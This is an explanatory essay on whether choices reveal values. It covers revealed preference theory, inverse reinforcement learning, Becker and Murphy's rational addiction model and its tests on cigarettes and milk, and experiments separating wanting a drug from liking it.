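# Inferring human values from choices, and why addictive drugs defeat the inference

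## What revealed preference infers from choices, and what it assumes

Revealed preference is a standard method in economics for inferring what people prefer from what they choose when they have alternatives. If tea and coffee cost the same and a customer buys coffee, the economist concludes that the customer prefers coffee. Suppose someone injects a person with heroin, and the person later seeks out more. The person could have spent the time and money on other things, so by the same reasoning the person prefers heroin. But the injection helped cause the seeking, so it is far from clear that this behaviour is evidence of what the person values in the way that buying coffee is.

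Tolerance, withdrawal, craving and cues all affect what a drug user chooses, but it would be odd to call any of them one of the user's values. Tolerance means that a drug's effect weakens with repeated use, so the user needs a larger dose to feel the same thing. Withdrawal is the bodily or mental illness that follows when a regular user stops or cuts down. Craving is a strong, temporary urge to take the drug. A cue is a place, person, object or mood that the user links with past use, and it can set off a craving long after the last dose.

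### Samuelson's proposal and the axioms

Most economists of the nineteenth century thought that people choose whatever gives them more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure and that economists should use rankings instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Paul Samuelson took this line of thought furthest. In 1938 he proposed to define preference by choice and leave out mental states, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". (Utility here means a numerical ranking of outcomes that a consistent chooser acts as if maximising.) Stanley Wong's *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* describes the aim as a theory of the consumer that uses only concepts corresponding to something observable. Samuelson replaced utility with a postulate that people behave consistently.

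That postulate is the weak axiom of revealed preference. A shopper who buys basket $x$ when she could have had basket $y$ for no more money reveals a preference for $x$ over $y$, and she must not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to chains, so that choosing $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$ rules out choosing $z$ over $x$. Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that an economist could observe the shopper's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at every possible price and income (Demuynck and Hjertstrand 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Nobody has data like that. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked from a finite list of purchases instead, and economists now mostly use his condition under the name Hal Varian later gave it, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

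*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines GARP as follows. On occasion $t$, a shopper faces prices $p^t$ and buys basket $x^t$. She weakly reveals a preference for $x^t$ over $y$ if $y$ would have cost no more at those prices, that is, if $p^t \cdot x^t \geq p^t \cdot y$. She strictly reveals it if $y$ would have cost less. Her purchases satisfy GARP if, whenever a chain of weak preferences leads from $x^1$ through other baskets to $x^K$, she does not strictly reveal a preference for $x^K$ over $x^1$.

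The condition can be illustrated with two shoppers who each spend £10 a week. Basket A holds 2 coffees and 4 cakes, and basket B holds 4 coffees and 2 cakes. Both shoppers buy A in the first week and B in the second, but they face different prices in the second week.

| | Price of a coffee | Price of a cake | Basket bought | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, both shoppers | £1 | £2 | A | £10 | £8 |
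| Week 2, first shopper | £1 | £3 | B | £14 | £10 |
| Week 2, second shopper | £2 | £1 | B | £8 | £10 |

In week 1 both shoppers reveal a strict preference for A, since they chose it even though B was £2 cheaper. The first shopper switches to B only when cakes have become so expensive that she cannot afford A, so her purchases pass the test. The second shopper buys B in a week when A is cheaper, which reveals a strict preference for B over A. That contradicts his choice in week 1, so his purchases fail.

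Afriat proved that a list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase on it. To find such a function, one looks for a utility number $u^t$ for each basket bought and a positive number $\lambda^t$ (roughly, what an extra pound was worth to the shopper at the time) such that, for every pair of occasions $s$ and $t$,

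$$u^s \leq u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

For the first shopper, the conditions are $u_B \leq u_A - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_A \leq u_B + 4\lambda_2$. The numbers $u_A = 3$, $u_B = 1$ and $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ satisfy both. Afriat's construction yields a complete utility function for $c$ coffees and $k$ cakes, the smaller of $c + 2k - 7$ and $c + 3k - 9$. Under this function, A is the best she could do on £10 in week 1 and B is the best in week 2. For the second shopper, the conditions are $u_B \leq u_A - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_A \leq u_B - 2\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 \leq 0$, which is impossible when both are positive.

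The theorem provides a test of shoppers' choices only because it rests on an assumption about what they want. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function, which describes someone who does not care what they get, fits any list of purchases. To obtain a test, the economist has to assume that near any basket there is always another that the shopper would like better. This assumption is mild for groceries, but it is still an assumption about the shopper's values, and it could not be inferred from any purchase.

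Passing the test is also weak evidence of anything beyond consistency. Real shoppers seem to do fairly well on it. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, found that the choices of 38 consumers were very close to utility maximisation. But a person who buys the same amounts of heroin and food every week, whatever the prices, would also pass, because identical purchases can never produce a loop.

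A person can also violate the axioms for good reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor to a friend's house stays for tea rather than going home. On the next visit the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. The visitor's choice between tea and home has reversed, although the only change is an extra option that the visitor did not take. This violates the weak axiom, but it is reasonable because the visitor learned something about the friend from the offer of cocaine. An economist can restore consistency by counting "tea with a friend who offers cocaine" as a different option from plain tea. But with enough freedom to redescribe options, an economist can make any record of choices consistent, and the test can no longer rule anything out. Somebody has to judge which differences between options matter to the chooser, and that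 judgement requires information beyond the choices themselves.

### Four things that "preference" can mean

Samuelson wanted to do without utility, but Houthakker's work brought it back, since a consumer who obeys the stronger axiom behaves just like one who maximises a utility function. Economists have disagreed ever since about what a preference describes. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that revealed preference is a broad programme containing several sharply different theories. Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "preference" for four different things.

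When someone buys a dose of heroin, the purchase is an observable choice. To explain it, an economist may posit a ranking in which heroin stood above the other uses of the money at the time. The buyer may also have a considered judgement about what would be best to do, which may well be to stay away from the dealer. The buyer's welfare, meaning how well life goes for them, is distinct from all of these, and everyone involved could be mistaken about it.

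The ranking and the considered judgement are the easiest to confuse. Some economists accept only the ranking, which they treat as a summary of choice patterns rather than a cause of them. Philosophers such as Daniel Hausman reply that preferences are states of mind, and that choices reflect other things too. In *On Sense and Preference*, James Fanciullo discusses Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. In one sense she prefers water, given everything that matters to her, including the promise. In another sense she prefers wine but gives it up. Fanciullo calls the first a behavioural preference and the second a genuine preference, which rests only on what attracts or repels her. Similarly, a patient who dreads the dentist but goes anyway wants to go in the behavioural sense.

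Fanciullo attributes to most economists the view that these distinctions matter little, because people choose something only if they prefer it, and getting what they prefer makes them better off. On this view, a record of choices is also a record of welfare. He suspects that the only motive for holding it is that it makes welfare measurable. As a counterexample, he points out that a person may prefer to suffer some harm so that another person escapes it. That choice is deliberate and not irrational, yet it leaves the chooser worse off. Amartya Sen had argued more generally that people choose out of concern for others, commitment to a cause, or a sense of justice, and that a notion of preference wide enough to cover all of these will not track the chooser's own good. Preference can be tied closely to choice or to welfare, but it is hard to see how to tie it closely to both.

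Fanciullo's answer is to connect behavioural preference with choice and genuine preference with welfare. That works for Jill, but it helps less with the person looking for heroin, whose attraction to the drug may be as genuine as any other, if "genuine" means felt enthusiasm. Samuelson was more cautious than many who took up his method. In a 1937 paper on how people weigh the future against the present, he disavowed any connection between welfare and the utility he was modelling.

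### What has to hold for a choice to show a value

Inferring welfare from choices therefore requires several assumptions, starting with a stable preference ranking. The second shopper in the table may have made a mistake, or he may have stopped liking cake between one week and the next, and his purchases would look the same either way. Preferences do change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, among other evidence, that feeding behaviour varies with blood sugar and sexual behaviour with hormones. A heroin user in withdrawal may well rank things differently a few hours later, after a dose. But if economists let the ranking change between any two purchases, they could explain any record of purchases but couldn't use it to predict anything, so they have to assume the ranking is stable for some period.

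The inference also assumes that the chooser's beliefs are correct. A person who pays for heroin but is sold powdered chalk has not shown a preference for chalk. One of Hausman's main arguments against equating preference with choice is that choices depend on what people believe will result. A man who tries heroin for the first time, believing he will not become addicted, might value the drug enormously, or might value it only a little and misjudge the risk. His choice alone does not show which.

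Revealed preference also assumes that people choose competently, but people miscalculate and suffer weakness of will. Some economists respond by looking for latent preferences, the ones a person would act on if perfectly rational, and measure welfare by how well those are satisfied. Fanciullo raises two worries. Since nobody is perfectly rational, it is unclear how anyone could find out what the latent preferences are. A perfectly rational version of a person might also have such different interests that satisfying them would leave the actual person indifferent or upset.

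Heroin most directly threatens the assumption that the thing being evaluated did not cause the choice. This assumption can fail while all the others hold, since the injected person may want the drug steadily, know exactly what it is and does, and pursue it with great skill. Suppose that before the injection this person always bought food when heroin cost the same or less, and that afterwards they always buy heroin when food costs the same or less. Together, the purchases violate GARP. If the economist splits the record at the injection, each half satisfies GARP, and Afriat's construction gives a utility function for each. The economist then has one ranking from before the drug and one from after it, but no purchase in either half was a choice between being in one state and being in the other. Someone would need that comparison to say whether the injection was good for the person.

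Requiring that nothing outside the person caused the preference would be too strong. Every taste has a cause, and habituation seems to shape what people like to eat. Someone who eats olives every day for a month may end up liking them, and most people would count that as a real preference even though the olives caused it. Something has to distinguish the olives from the heroin, but the record of purchases has the same form in both cases. The difference may lie in what the person thinks of the change, how it came about, or what it does to the rest of their life.

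### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists faced a similar problem in getting machines to learn from people. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, and the algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. The reward function scores states and actions, and is the machine-learning counterpart of a utility function. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) makes the link with economics explicit by defining the task as finding out an agent's preferences.

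In their formulation the observer knows how the environment works, that is, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and sees the sequence of states and actions. The rewards stay hidden. The observer assumes that the agent is trying to maximise total reward, with later rewards discounted, and that it comes close to succeeding. "Close" needs a precise meaning, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use the softmax rule. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, the probability of its choosing $a$ is

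$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\eta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\eta\, Q(s,a'))}.$$

The number $\eta$ is the rationality parameter, also called the inverse temperature. At $\eta = 0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\eta$ grows it takes the best action more reliably. The observer uses Bayes' theorem to infer both the reward function and $\eta$. They start with prior probabilities for the candidate reward functions and values of $\eta$, calculate how probable the observed actions would be under each candidate, and shift belief towards the candidates that make those actions more probable.

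Here is the simplest case. A person repeatedly faces a choice between heroin and a meal and takes the heroin 90% of the time. Dividing one softmax probability by the other, the denominators cancel and

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9 = \exp\big(\eta\,(Q_{\text{heroin}} - Q_{\text{meal}})\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q_{\text{heroin}} - Q_{\text{meal}} = \frac{\ln 9}{\eta} \approx \frac{2.2}{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ the gap is 2.2. With $\eta = 2$ it is 1.1, and with $\eta = 0.1$ it is 22. The frequencies are the same throughout, because they fix only the product of $\eta$ and the gap. They leave the scale of utility open, since doubling every $Q$ and halving $\eta$ changes no probability. They also leave open a constant, since adding 5 to both values cancels out of the fraction. An observer can therefore conclude that heroin ranks above the meal under the softmax assumption, but cannot say whether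 either is good, or whether 2.2 is a lot. (Purchases like the two shoppers' pin down even less. Any relabelling of the utility numbers that keeps their order explains them equally well.)

Under this rule, the option a person takes more often is inferred to be more valuable for any positive $\eta$. An observer who hears about the injection and decides that this person is not choosing very rationally would naturally lower $\eta$, which perversely raises the inferred value of heroin over the meal. This happens because the rule treats error as random noise around the best action and cannot represent a steady pull towards the worse option. A 90% majority for heroin in spite of heavy noise therefore has to mean that heroin has a very large advantage.

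Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report that their method recovers preferences accurately even when the agent acts sub-optimally, and that the behaviour they compute from the inferred rewards serves those preferences better than the agent's own behaviour did. The hope is that a machine could work out what a person wants and then pursue it better than the person could. That requires the right account of how the person goes wrong. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis note that their framework would accept accounts other than softmax, but the modeller still has to choose one, and behaviour alone does not determine which is correct.

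The observer in these methods only watches, but in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning it also acts. A human and an AI system play a game in which both are scored by the human's reward function. Only the human knows that function at the outset, so the AI has to infer it from what the human does while already acting on its best guess. The human, in turn, has a reason to behave informatively, for instance by demonstrating a task slowly instead of just getting it done. Since the AI scores well only when the human does, researchers have found this an attractive model for a machine that serves people. But unlike an economist reading till receipts, the AI can affect the person whose behaviour it uses as evidence, and some of its possible actions, such as injecting the person with heroin, would change what that person goes on to choose.

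## Rational addiction: drug use as a consistent preference

An economist who splits a drug user's purchases at the first dose gets two preference rankings and no way to compare them. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy instead use a single ranking for both periods. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), they claim that addictions, even strong ones, usually involve "forward-looking maximization with stable preferences". On their account, a heroin user's choices change as past use accumulates, but the ranking behind them stays the same because it took past use into account from the start. If they are right, drug use is evidence of what people value.

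### The model

At each moment a person gets utility $u(y, c, S)$ from ordinary goods $y$, current use of the drug $c$, and the consumption stock $S$, which measures past use. Use adds to the stock, and the stock decays at a rate $\delta$ as the effects of past use wear off:

$$\dot S = c - \delta S.$$

The person chooses a whole path of future use to maximise lifetime utility,

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\sigma t}\, u(y, c, S)\, dt,$$

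where $\sigma$ is the rate at which they discount the future. They have to stay within a budget, and a large stock may also reduce their earnings. They know in advance how fast the drug wears off, what it will do to them and what it will cost. A dose of a harmful drug therefore costs them more than the dealer charges. Becker and Murphy call the total the full price, which is the market price plus the money value of the harm that the dose will do later through the stock.

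The model represents two standard findings about harmful addictions, tolerance and reinforcement. Tolerance in the model means that the same dose gives less utility when the stock is larger. Reinforcement means that using more of a good now leads a person to use more of it later, and Becker and Murphy define someone as potentially addicted to a good if this happens.

Whether this happens depends on two opposing effects. A larger stock can make the next dose more worth having, which pushes use up. But a larger stock may also make each further addition to it more harmful, which raises the full price and pushes use down. Becker and Murphy use the term adjacent complementarity for the case in which the upward push wins. When utility is quadratic, the condition is

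$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}.$$

Here $\alpha_{cS}$ is how much an extra unit of stock adds to the marginal utility of the drug, and $\alpha_{SS}$, which is negative, measures how quickly the harm from the stock accelerates. Heavy discounting and fast decay make the left side larger because they reduce the weight of later harm. So the model implies that people who care little about the future are more prone to harmful addictions.

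A steady state is a level of use that exactly replaces what decays, so that the stock stays constant. With weak complementarity, someone who strays from the steady state drifts back to it. With strong complementarity they move further and further away. Becker and Murphy's equations make the steady state unstable when

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS} - \delta(\sigma + \delta)\,\alpha_{cc},$$

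where $\alpha_{cc}$, also negative, measures how quickly the marginal utility of the drug falls as the dose rises. Suppose that $\sigma = \delta = 0.5$, $\alpha_{SS} = -0.5$ and $\alpha_{cc} = -1$. The good is addictive once $\alpha_{cS}$ exceeds 1/3, and the steady state becomes unstable once it exceeds 2/3. At 0.5, use and stock build up together but level off. At 0.7, a person whose stock is slightly above the steady state uses more and more, while a person slightly below it ends up abstaining.

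If complementarity weakens as the stock grows, there can be a second, stable steady state at a high level of use. Then few people use a little for long. Most either abstain or use a lot, and Becker and Murphy think that cigarettes and cocaine show this pattern. A temporary event can also have permanent effects. A soldier under great stress in Vietnam might use heroin, build up a large stock, and remain addicted after coming home, although the same person would have abstained without the war. (Most addicted veterans did in fact stop when they returned, as Becker and Murphy acknowledge.)

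The model also explains why people quit "cold turkey" rather than tapering off. When complementarity is very strong, there is a critical level of the stock near which moderate use is worse than either heavy use or none. The best plan is heavy use if the stock is just above that level, because each dose makes later doses more worthwhile, and no use if it is just below. A small fall in the stock or a small rise in price can therefore make a person switch abruptly from heavy use to none. The person accepts the pain of quitting, a large loss now, for a larger gain later. Becker and Murphy conclude that weak will isn't needed to explain this behavior.

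### First use as evidence about the value of being addicted

A two-period example shows what an economist can infer using this model. Suppose a person gets the following utility in each period, depending on whether they have used the drug before.

| | Abstains this period | Uses this period |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used | 10 | 11 |
| Has used before | 6 | 9 |

Past use triples the gain from using, from 1 to 3, which is why the person continues. It also lowers the best level they can reach, from 11 to 9. Anyone who uses in the first period will use again in the second, since 9 is better than 6, and will get 20 in total. Anyone who abstains in the first period will use in the second, since there is no third period in which to pay for it, and will get 21. A patient person therefore waits. Now suppose that a unit of utility in the second period counts for only $d$ units in the first. The person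 starts at once if

$$11 + 9d > 10 + 11d, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad d < 0.5.$$

An economist watching an impatient person sees them use the drug twice. The second use shows only that, having used before, they are better off using than abstaining. Utilities of 9 for using and 6 for abstaining would lead to the same choice as 109 and 106, or −1 and −4. Economists would call this a conditional preference, which ranks the options within a state but does not rank that state against others. The same limitation applies to every later purchase, even if there are a thousand.

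The first use is more informative, because only then does the person choose between having a habit and not having one. In the example, they gain 1 immediately and afterwards lose 2 from the best level they can reach. More generally, if the later loss is $L$, a foreseeing person starts only if $1 > dL$. Suppose an economist knows that someone's discount factor is 0.9 and sees them start. The economist can conclude that $L$ is less than about 1.1, so for this person life with the habit is not much worse than life without it. In this way the model lets choices reveal welfare even when the drug causes most of them. A person who foresaw the addicted life and started anyway has judged it worth having, along with the pleasure of getting there. (If someone else administers the first dose, the person never makes this choice.)

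The economist can make this inference only if they already know the discount factor and the immediate gain. A person with a discount factor of 0.4 would start even if the later loss were as high as 2.4, so the same first use could come from a patient person taking a mild drug or an impatient person taking a harsher one.

The full model leaves more open than this, as a short calculation shows. Take any person in the model and make the drug more pleasant by adding $kc$ to their utility at every moment, where $k$ is a positive number. At the same time, make the stock more harmful by subtracting $k(\sigma + \delta)S$. Substituting $c = \dot S + \delta S$ and integrating by parts, the total change in lifetime utility is

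$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\sigma t}\big[kc - k(\sigma+\delta)S\big]\,dt = -kS_0,$$

where $S_0$ is the stock that the person begins with. Nothing they do later can alter $S_0$, so their best plan is the same for every value of $k$, whatever the prices. For someone who has never used, $S_0 = 0$, and the extra pleasure and the extra harm cancel exactly. For someone who begins with a stock, the cost of having it grows with $k$ without limit. Even a perfect record of drug use therefore cannot show how bad it is to be given a habit, although every assumption of the model holds. It can only show whether starting was worthwhile for a person who chose to start.

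The same calculation affects the comparison between acquiring a taste for olives and acquiring one for heroin. Becker and Murphy call an addiction harmful if the stock lowers utility and earnings, and beneficial if it raises them, with jogging and religion among their examples of the second kind. They point out that reinforcement works the same way in both. An economist can also turn a beneficial stock into a harmful one through the choice of $k$, without changing any purchases. Unless the harm shows up in something else, such as wages, the economist needs information from outside the record to tell the two kinds apart.

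The model's treatment of impatience also involves a judgement about value. Becker and Murphy allow any rate of discounting, however steep, and describe this as a weak concept of rationality. They even ask whether someone who largely neglects the future should count as rational. The impatient person in the table gets 20 where waiting would have given 21, and in the model this is still their best choice. Someone who thinks that both periods of a life matter equally would call the same behaviour a mistake that left the person worse off by 1.

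Critics objected that the model portrays addicts as happy, when many are miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that a divorce or a death can lead a person to become addicted, and that this person is unhappy but would be even unhappier without the drug. The reply works for misery that comes before the drug, and the model also allows the stock of past consumption to make people unhappier than they used to be. The reply works less well for people who say that they want to stop and cannot. Becker and Murphy compare them to single people who say that they want to marry but are unable to, and take both to mean that the person will change once they find a way to make the long-term benefits exceed the short-term costs. That might be true of some smokers. But Becker and Murphy restate the complaint in the model's terms without giving evidence that this is what smokers mean.

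Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, made more room for regret by dropping the assumption that people know what the drug will do to them. In their model, only some people are susceptible to addiction, and nobody knows for certain whether they are. People learn by using the drug and revise their beliefs sensibly. Some discover that they are susceptible only after forming a habit. They regret having started, although starting was reasonable given what they believed.

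The two-period example shows this if past use has the effects in the table only for susceptible people and everyone else's utilities stay at 10 and 11. A perfectly patient person who thinks they have a 20% chance of being susceptible expects $11 + 0.2 \times 9 + 0.8 \times 11 = 21.6$ from starting and 21 from waiting, so they start. If they turn out to be susceptible, they get 20 and wish they had waited. They judged a one-in-five risk of addiction worth taking and would have refused if they had been sure of it, but an economist who assumed perfect foresight would conclude that they had judged the addicted life worth having. To infer the value of being addicted from a first use, the economist also has to know what the person believed about the risk. Someone who badly underestimated it could make the same choice.

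### Tests on cigarettes and milk

Becker and Murphy's theory predicts that if smokers hear that cigarettes will become more expensive next year, they will smoke less this year, because smoking now adds to a habit that makes next year's cigarettes harder to give up. Theories of short-sighted habit predict that smokers will cut back only once the price rises.

Becker and Murphy also offered some evidence that smokers think ahead about their health. By their account, cigarette consumption per person was down 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. They also report that smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although the worst effects were decades away for them. This is good evidence that smokers don't ignore the future entirely, but a smoker can respond to a warning and still give future illness much less weight than they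 would endorse on reflection.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) tested the prediction that lower past and future prices raise present smoking. They used yearly cigarette sales per person in the American states from 1955 to 1985. In the 1990 working-paper version, they estimated the following effects of a 10% price rise.

| Price rise of 10% | Period measured | Fall in consumption |
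|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Short run | 4% |
| Permanent | Long run | 7.5% |
| One period only | Same period | 3% |
| One period only | Period before | 0.7% |
| One period only | Period after | 1.5% |

The signs and the ordering are what the theory predicts. The 0.7% fall in the period before the price rise matters most for the claim about foresight, and it is small. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* estimated demand separately by age and education, and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than others. This is a problem for any welfare conclusion that rests on first use, since people who start smoking are often young.

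The usual test of the theory then came into doubt. Economists regress this year's consumption on this year's price and on consumption in the years before and after. If next year's consumption helps to predict this year's, they count that as evidence that people look ahead. When Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same test to groceries in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, milk, eggs and oranges were classified as rationally addictive.

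Oranges are not plausibly addictive, so Auld and Grootendorst used simulated data to find out why the test had suggested they were. They found that false evidence of addiction is likely when consumption changes slowly, because each year's consumption then resembles that of the years before and after. It is also likely when even a small part of the variation in prices responds to demand, and with some common statistical techniques. They concluded that time-series data will often be unable to distinguish rational addiction from simple persistence. The results for cigarettes may still be right, but the test is weak evidence for them because milk also passes it.

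In defense of the theory, Dragone and Raggi blamed the regression equation for the milk result. The theory also implies a simpler equation, which describes the path a forward-looking consumer would follow and does not use next year's consumption to predict this year's. When they estimated that equation instead, milk buyers showed habit but no foresight, while cigarette buyers still behaved as the theory predicts. This restores some of the evidence for foresight among smokers, but it does not show that they foresee accurately or approve of the plan they are following.

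The standard equation has another limitation that matters more for welfare. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2020), in *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, point out that it cannot distinguish smokers who stick to their plans from smokers who look ahead but keep abandoning their plans because of present bias, the extra weight they give to the immediate moment, since both kinds react to future prices. Piccoli and Tiezzi built a more general equation to separate the two and estimated it on a panel of Russian tobacco users. If a smoker keeps abandoning plans, an economist cannot treat each cigarette as part of a lifetime plan the smoker endorses, so evidence of foresight alone cannot support Becker and Murphy's welfare claim.

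All these regressions also depend on assumptions about the form of the utility function. Other economists avoided those assumptions by returning to the methods of Samuelson and Afriat. *Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2009) derives conditions that a list of purchases satisfies exactly when some utility function with rational habits could have produced it. *I'll Never Forget My First Cigarette* (Demuynck and Verriest, 2013) does the same for a model in which all past use affects the consumer through a single stock, as in Becker and Murphy. A computer can check these conditions by linear programming.

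Demuynck and Verriest tested their conditions on the cigarette purchases of Spanish households. They compared the stock model with one in which only recent use matters and with a life-cycle model in which past use does not matter at all. They scored each model on predictive success, which is higher when the model fits more of the observed households and lower when random purchases would fit it too. The stock model scored best. This is better evidence than a simple pass, because adding a stock gives a model more ways to fit any record. But all the models assume consumers who plan ahead, so the result supports long memory over short memory but is much weaker evidence about whether consumers plan or act on impulse.

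Purchases may also fail to show whether present enjoyment of a drug depends on past use (habit formation) or on the prospect of future use (anticipation). Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, compared models of the two and found them equivalent when no assumptions are made about the form of the utility function. The same purchase record could then fit a smoker driven by past cigarettes or one who enjoys looking forward to the next. These explanations have quite different implications for how taking the cigarettes away would affect the smoker's welfare.

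### Does a model that predicts drug use also measure welfare?

The economist Ole Rogeberg thinks the whole literature goes wrong in the step from predicting behaviour to judging welfare. In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004), he called rational addiction theories unfalsifiable and said that they rest on "wildly inaccurate assumptions selectively justified by ad-hoc stories". When the statistician Andrew Gelman published a message from Rogeberg on his blog (Gelman 2009), readers disputed the claim that the theories are unfalsifiable. One commenter argued that the theory makes clear predictions about how addicts respond to prices, and that nobody had thought to look for responses to future prices before Becker and Murphy. On this defence, perfect foresight is a mathematical convenience, and attacking it misses the point.

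Rogeberg then narrowed his claim. He accepted that the theory might predict some things well, but said that this was no great achievement. A modeller can produce constant, rising, cyclical or chaotic consumption, with sudden or gradual quitting, by changing the number of stocks and how they behave. Becker and Murphy, for example, explain binge eating by adding a second stock, body weight, which builds up more slowly than the appetite for food. Rogeberg also imagined a theory in which rubber balls bounce to minimise unpleasant internal pressure. Such a theory might predict the bouncing very accurately, but nobody could learn anything from it about the ball's welfare.

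The analogy is a little unfair, since smokers do have welfare and do make some plans. Gelman accepted that smokers respond to prices and behave rationally in some ways, such as wanting a good deal on cigarettes. He objected to explaining addiction entirely as rational, because some people want to quit and cannot. Still, Rogeberg's point about inference is correct. Defenders of rational addiction can reasonably say that a false assumption is harmless if they want only predictions and the predictions are right. But conclusions about welfare depend entirely on the assumption that people foresaw the habit and accepted it. If that assumption is false, a model that predicts cigarette sales very well will still imply that smokers are better off for having started, when they may not be.

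Rogeberg has also defended theories with bizarre assumptions, within limits. Rogeberg and Nordberg (2005) argue in *A defence of absurd theories in economics* that such a theory can be a convenient way to bundle facts for use in a larger explanation, but is legitimate only if economists conclude nothing from it beyond what those facts imply. By that standard, an economist could use rational addiction to forecast cigarette tax revenue, since sales data bear directly on the forecast, but not to draw conclusions about welfare. Rogeberg (2020) takes much the same position in *Addiction Classics*, calling the theory a successful contribution to rational choice theory but giving reasons to dismiss it as an explanation of real addiction or a measure of addiction's effects on welfare.

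In *Rational addiction theory*, Hans Olav Melberg (2009) reports his survey of academics who had written about rational addiction. A majority considered the literature a success story for economic reasoning but also believed that the empirical evidence was weak. Melberg warned that policymakers should know if the participants regard the literature as an intellectual game, and Melberg and Rogeberg (2010) repeated the warning in the published version. The respondents may have valued the theory for something other than its fit to data, such as showing that addiction and rational choice are compatible. But most also thought that it had useful implications for the real world, though they disagreed about what those implications were and what kind of evidence would confirm the theory.

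## What experiments show about why people take addictive drugs

Economists who study cigarette sales can see what people buy but have to assume why they buy it. Psychologists and pharmacologists can test some of those assumptions. They can give a volunteer a drug, ask how it feels, and measure how hard the volunteer then works for the next dose. They can also ask a patient to price the same dose during a craving and after it has passed. People sometimes work for doses they cannot feel, and patients sometimes put quite different prices on the same dose depending on whether they are craving it, so drug-taking is not evidence of values in the simple way that buying coffee is.

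### Wanting a drug without liking it

For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and keep taking it to avoid withdrawal. This explanation fits revealed preference fairly well, because a person might sensibly value both pleasure and relief from illness. But nicotine gives little pleasure, cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and many people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitisation theory in 1993 partly to explain such cases. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence since then.

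The theory separates wanting from liking. Liking is the pleasure of consuming something. Wanting, in this sense, is a pull towards a reward and the cues that predict it, and it depends on the brain chemical dopamine. It differs from a considered desire because a person can feel the pull towards something they have decided against. It sometimes affects behaviour without the person noticing.

The distinction came from experiments on rats. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can use these reactions to measure liking. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in the parts of the brain that drive rats towards rewards. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily again, but they still showed the normal signs of pleasure when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats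 pursue food more eagerly, but they did not seem to like it any better.

In vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues. This change, called sensitisation, can last for years after they stop. It makes them want the drug more without making them like it more. The wanting comes in bursts, usually when a cue appears, so someone who sincerely intends to quit may still find the drug very hard to refuse when they meet an old dealer.

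Robinson and Berridge claim only that addicted people's wanting for a drug grows more than their liking for it. They agree with critics who object that many addicted people enjoy their drug as much as ever, and they accept some blame for the misunderstanding, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking declining. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

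The clearest human evidence that people will work for a drug without enjoying it comes from a small morphine experiment. Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, recruited five volunteers who had injected heroin in the past. Every 100 presses of a lever produced a brief flash of light, and the thirtieth flash came with an injection, so each injection required 3,000 presses. The volunteers could earn one injection each weekday, and the dose changed from week to week.

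| Injection | Volunteers who kept working for it | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | None | – |
| 3.75 mg morphine | 4 of 5 | No different from placebo |
| 7.5 and 15 mg | 5 of 5 | Inconsistent |
| 30 mg | 5 of 5 | Liked the drug and identified it as "dope" |

The placebo result rules out the simplest explanation, that the volunteers pressed the levers out of boredom. They were working for the morphine, although they did not report feeling it. The questionnaires may have missed some faint comfort. Five people is also a very small sample, and at the largest dose the volunteers both worked for the drug and reported liking it. The experiment shows that people can work for an opioid without reporting that they like it, but not that heroin users get no pleasure from heroin.

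The researcher Marian Fischman let cocaine users choose between two buttons. One delivered saline and the other a dose of cocaine too small to affect their mood or detectably change their heart rate. They told her that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An economist would infer from their choices that they preferred cocaine, although they denied having that preference.

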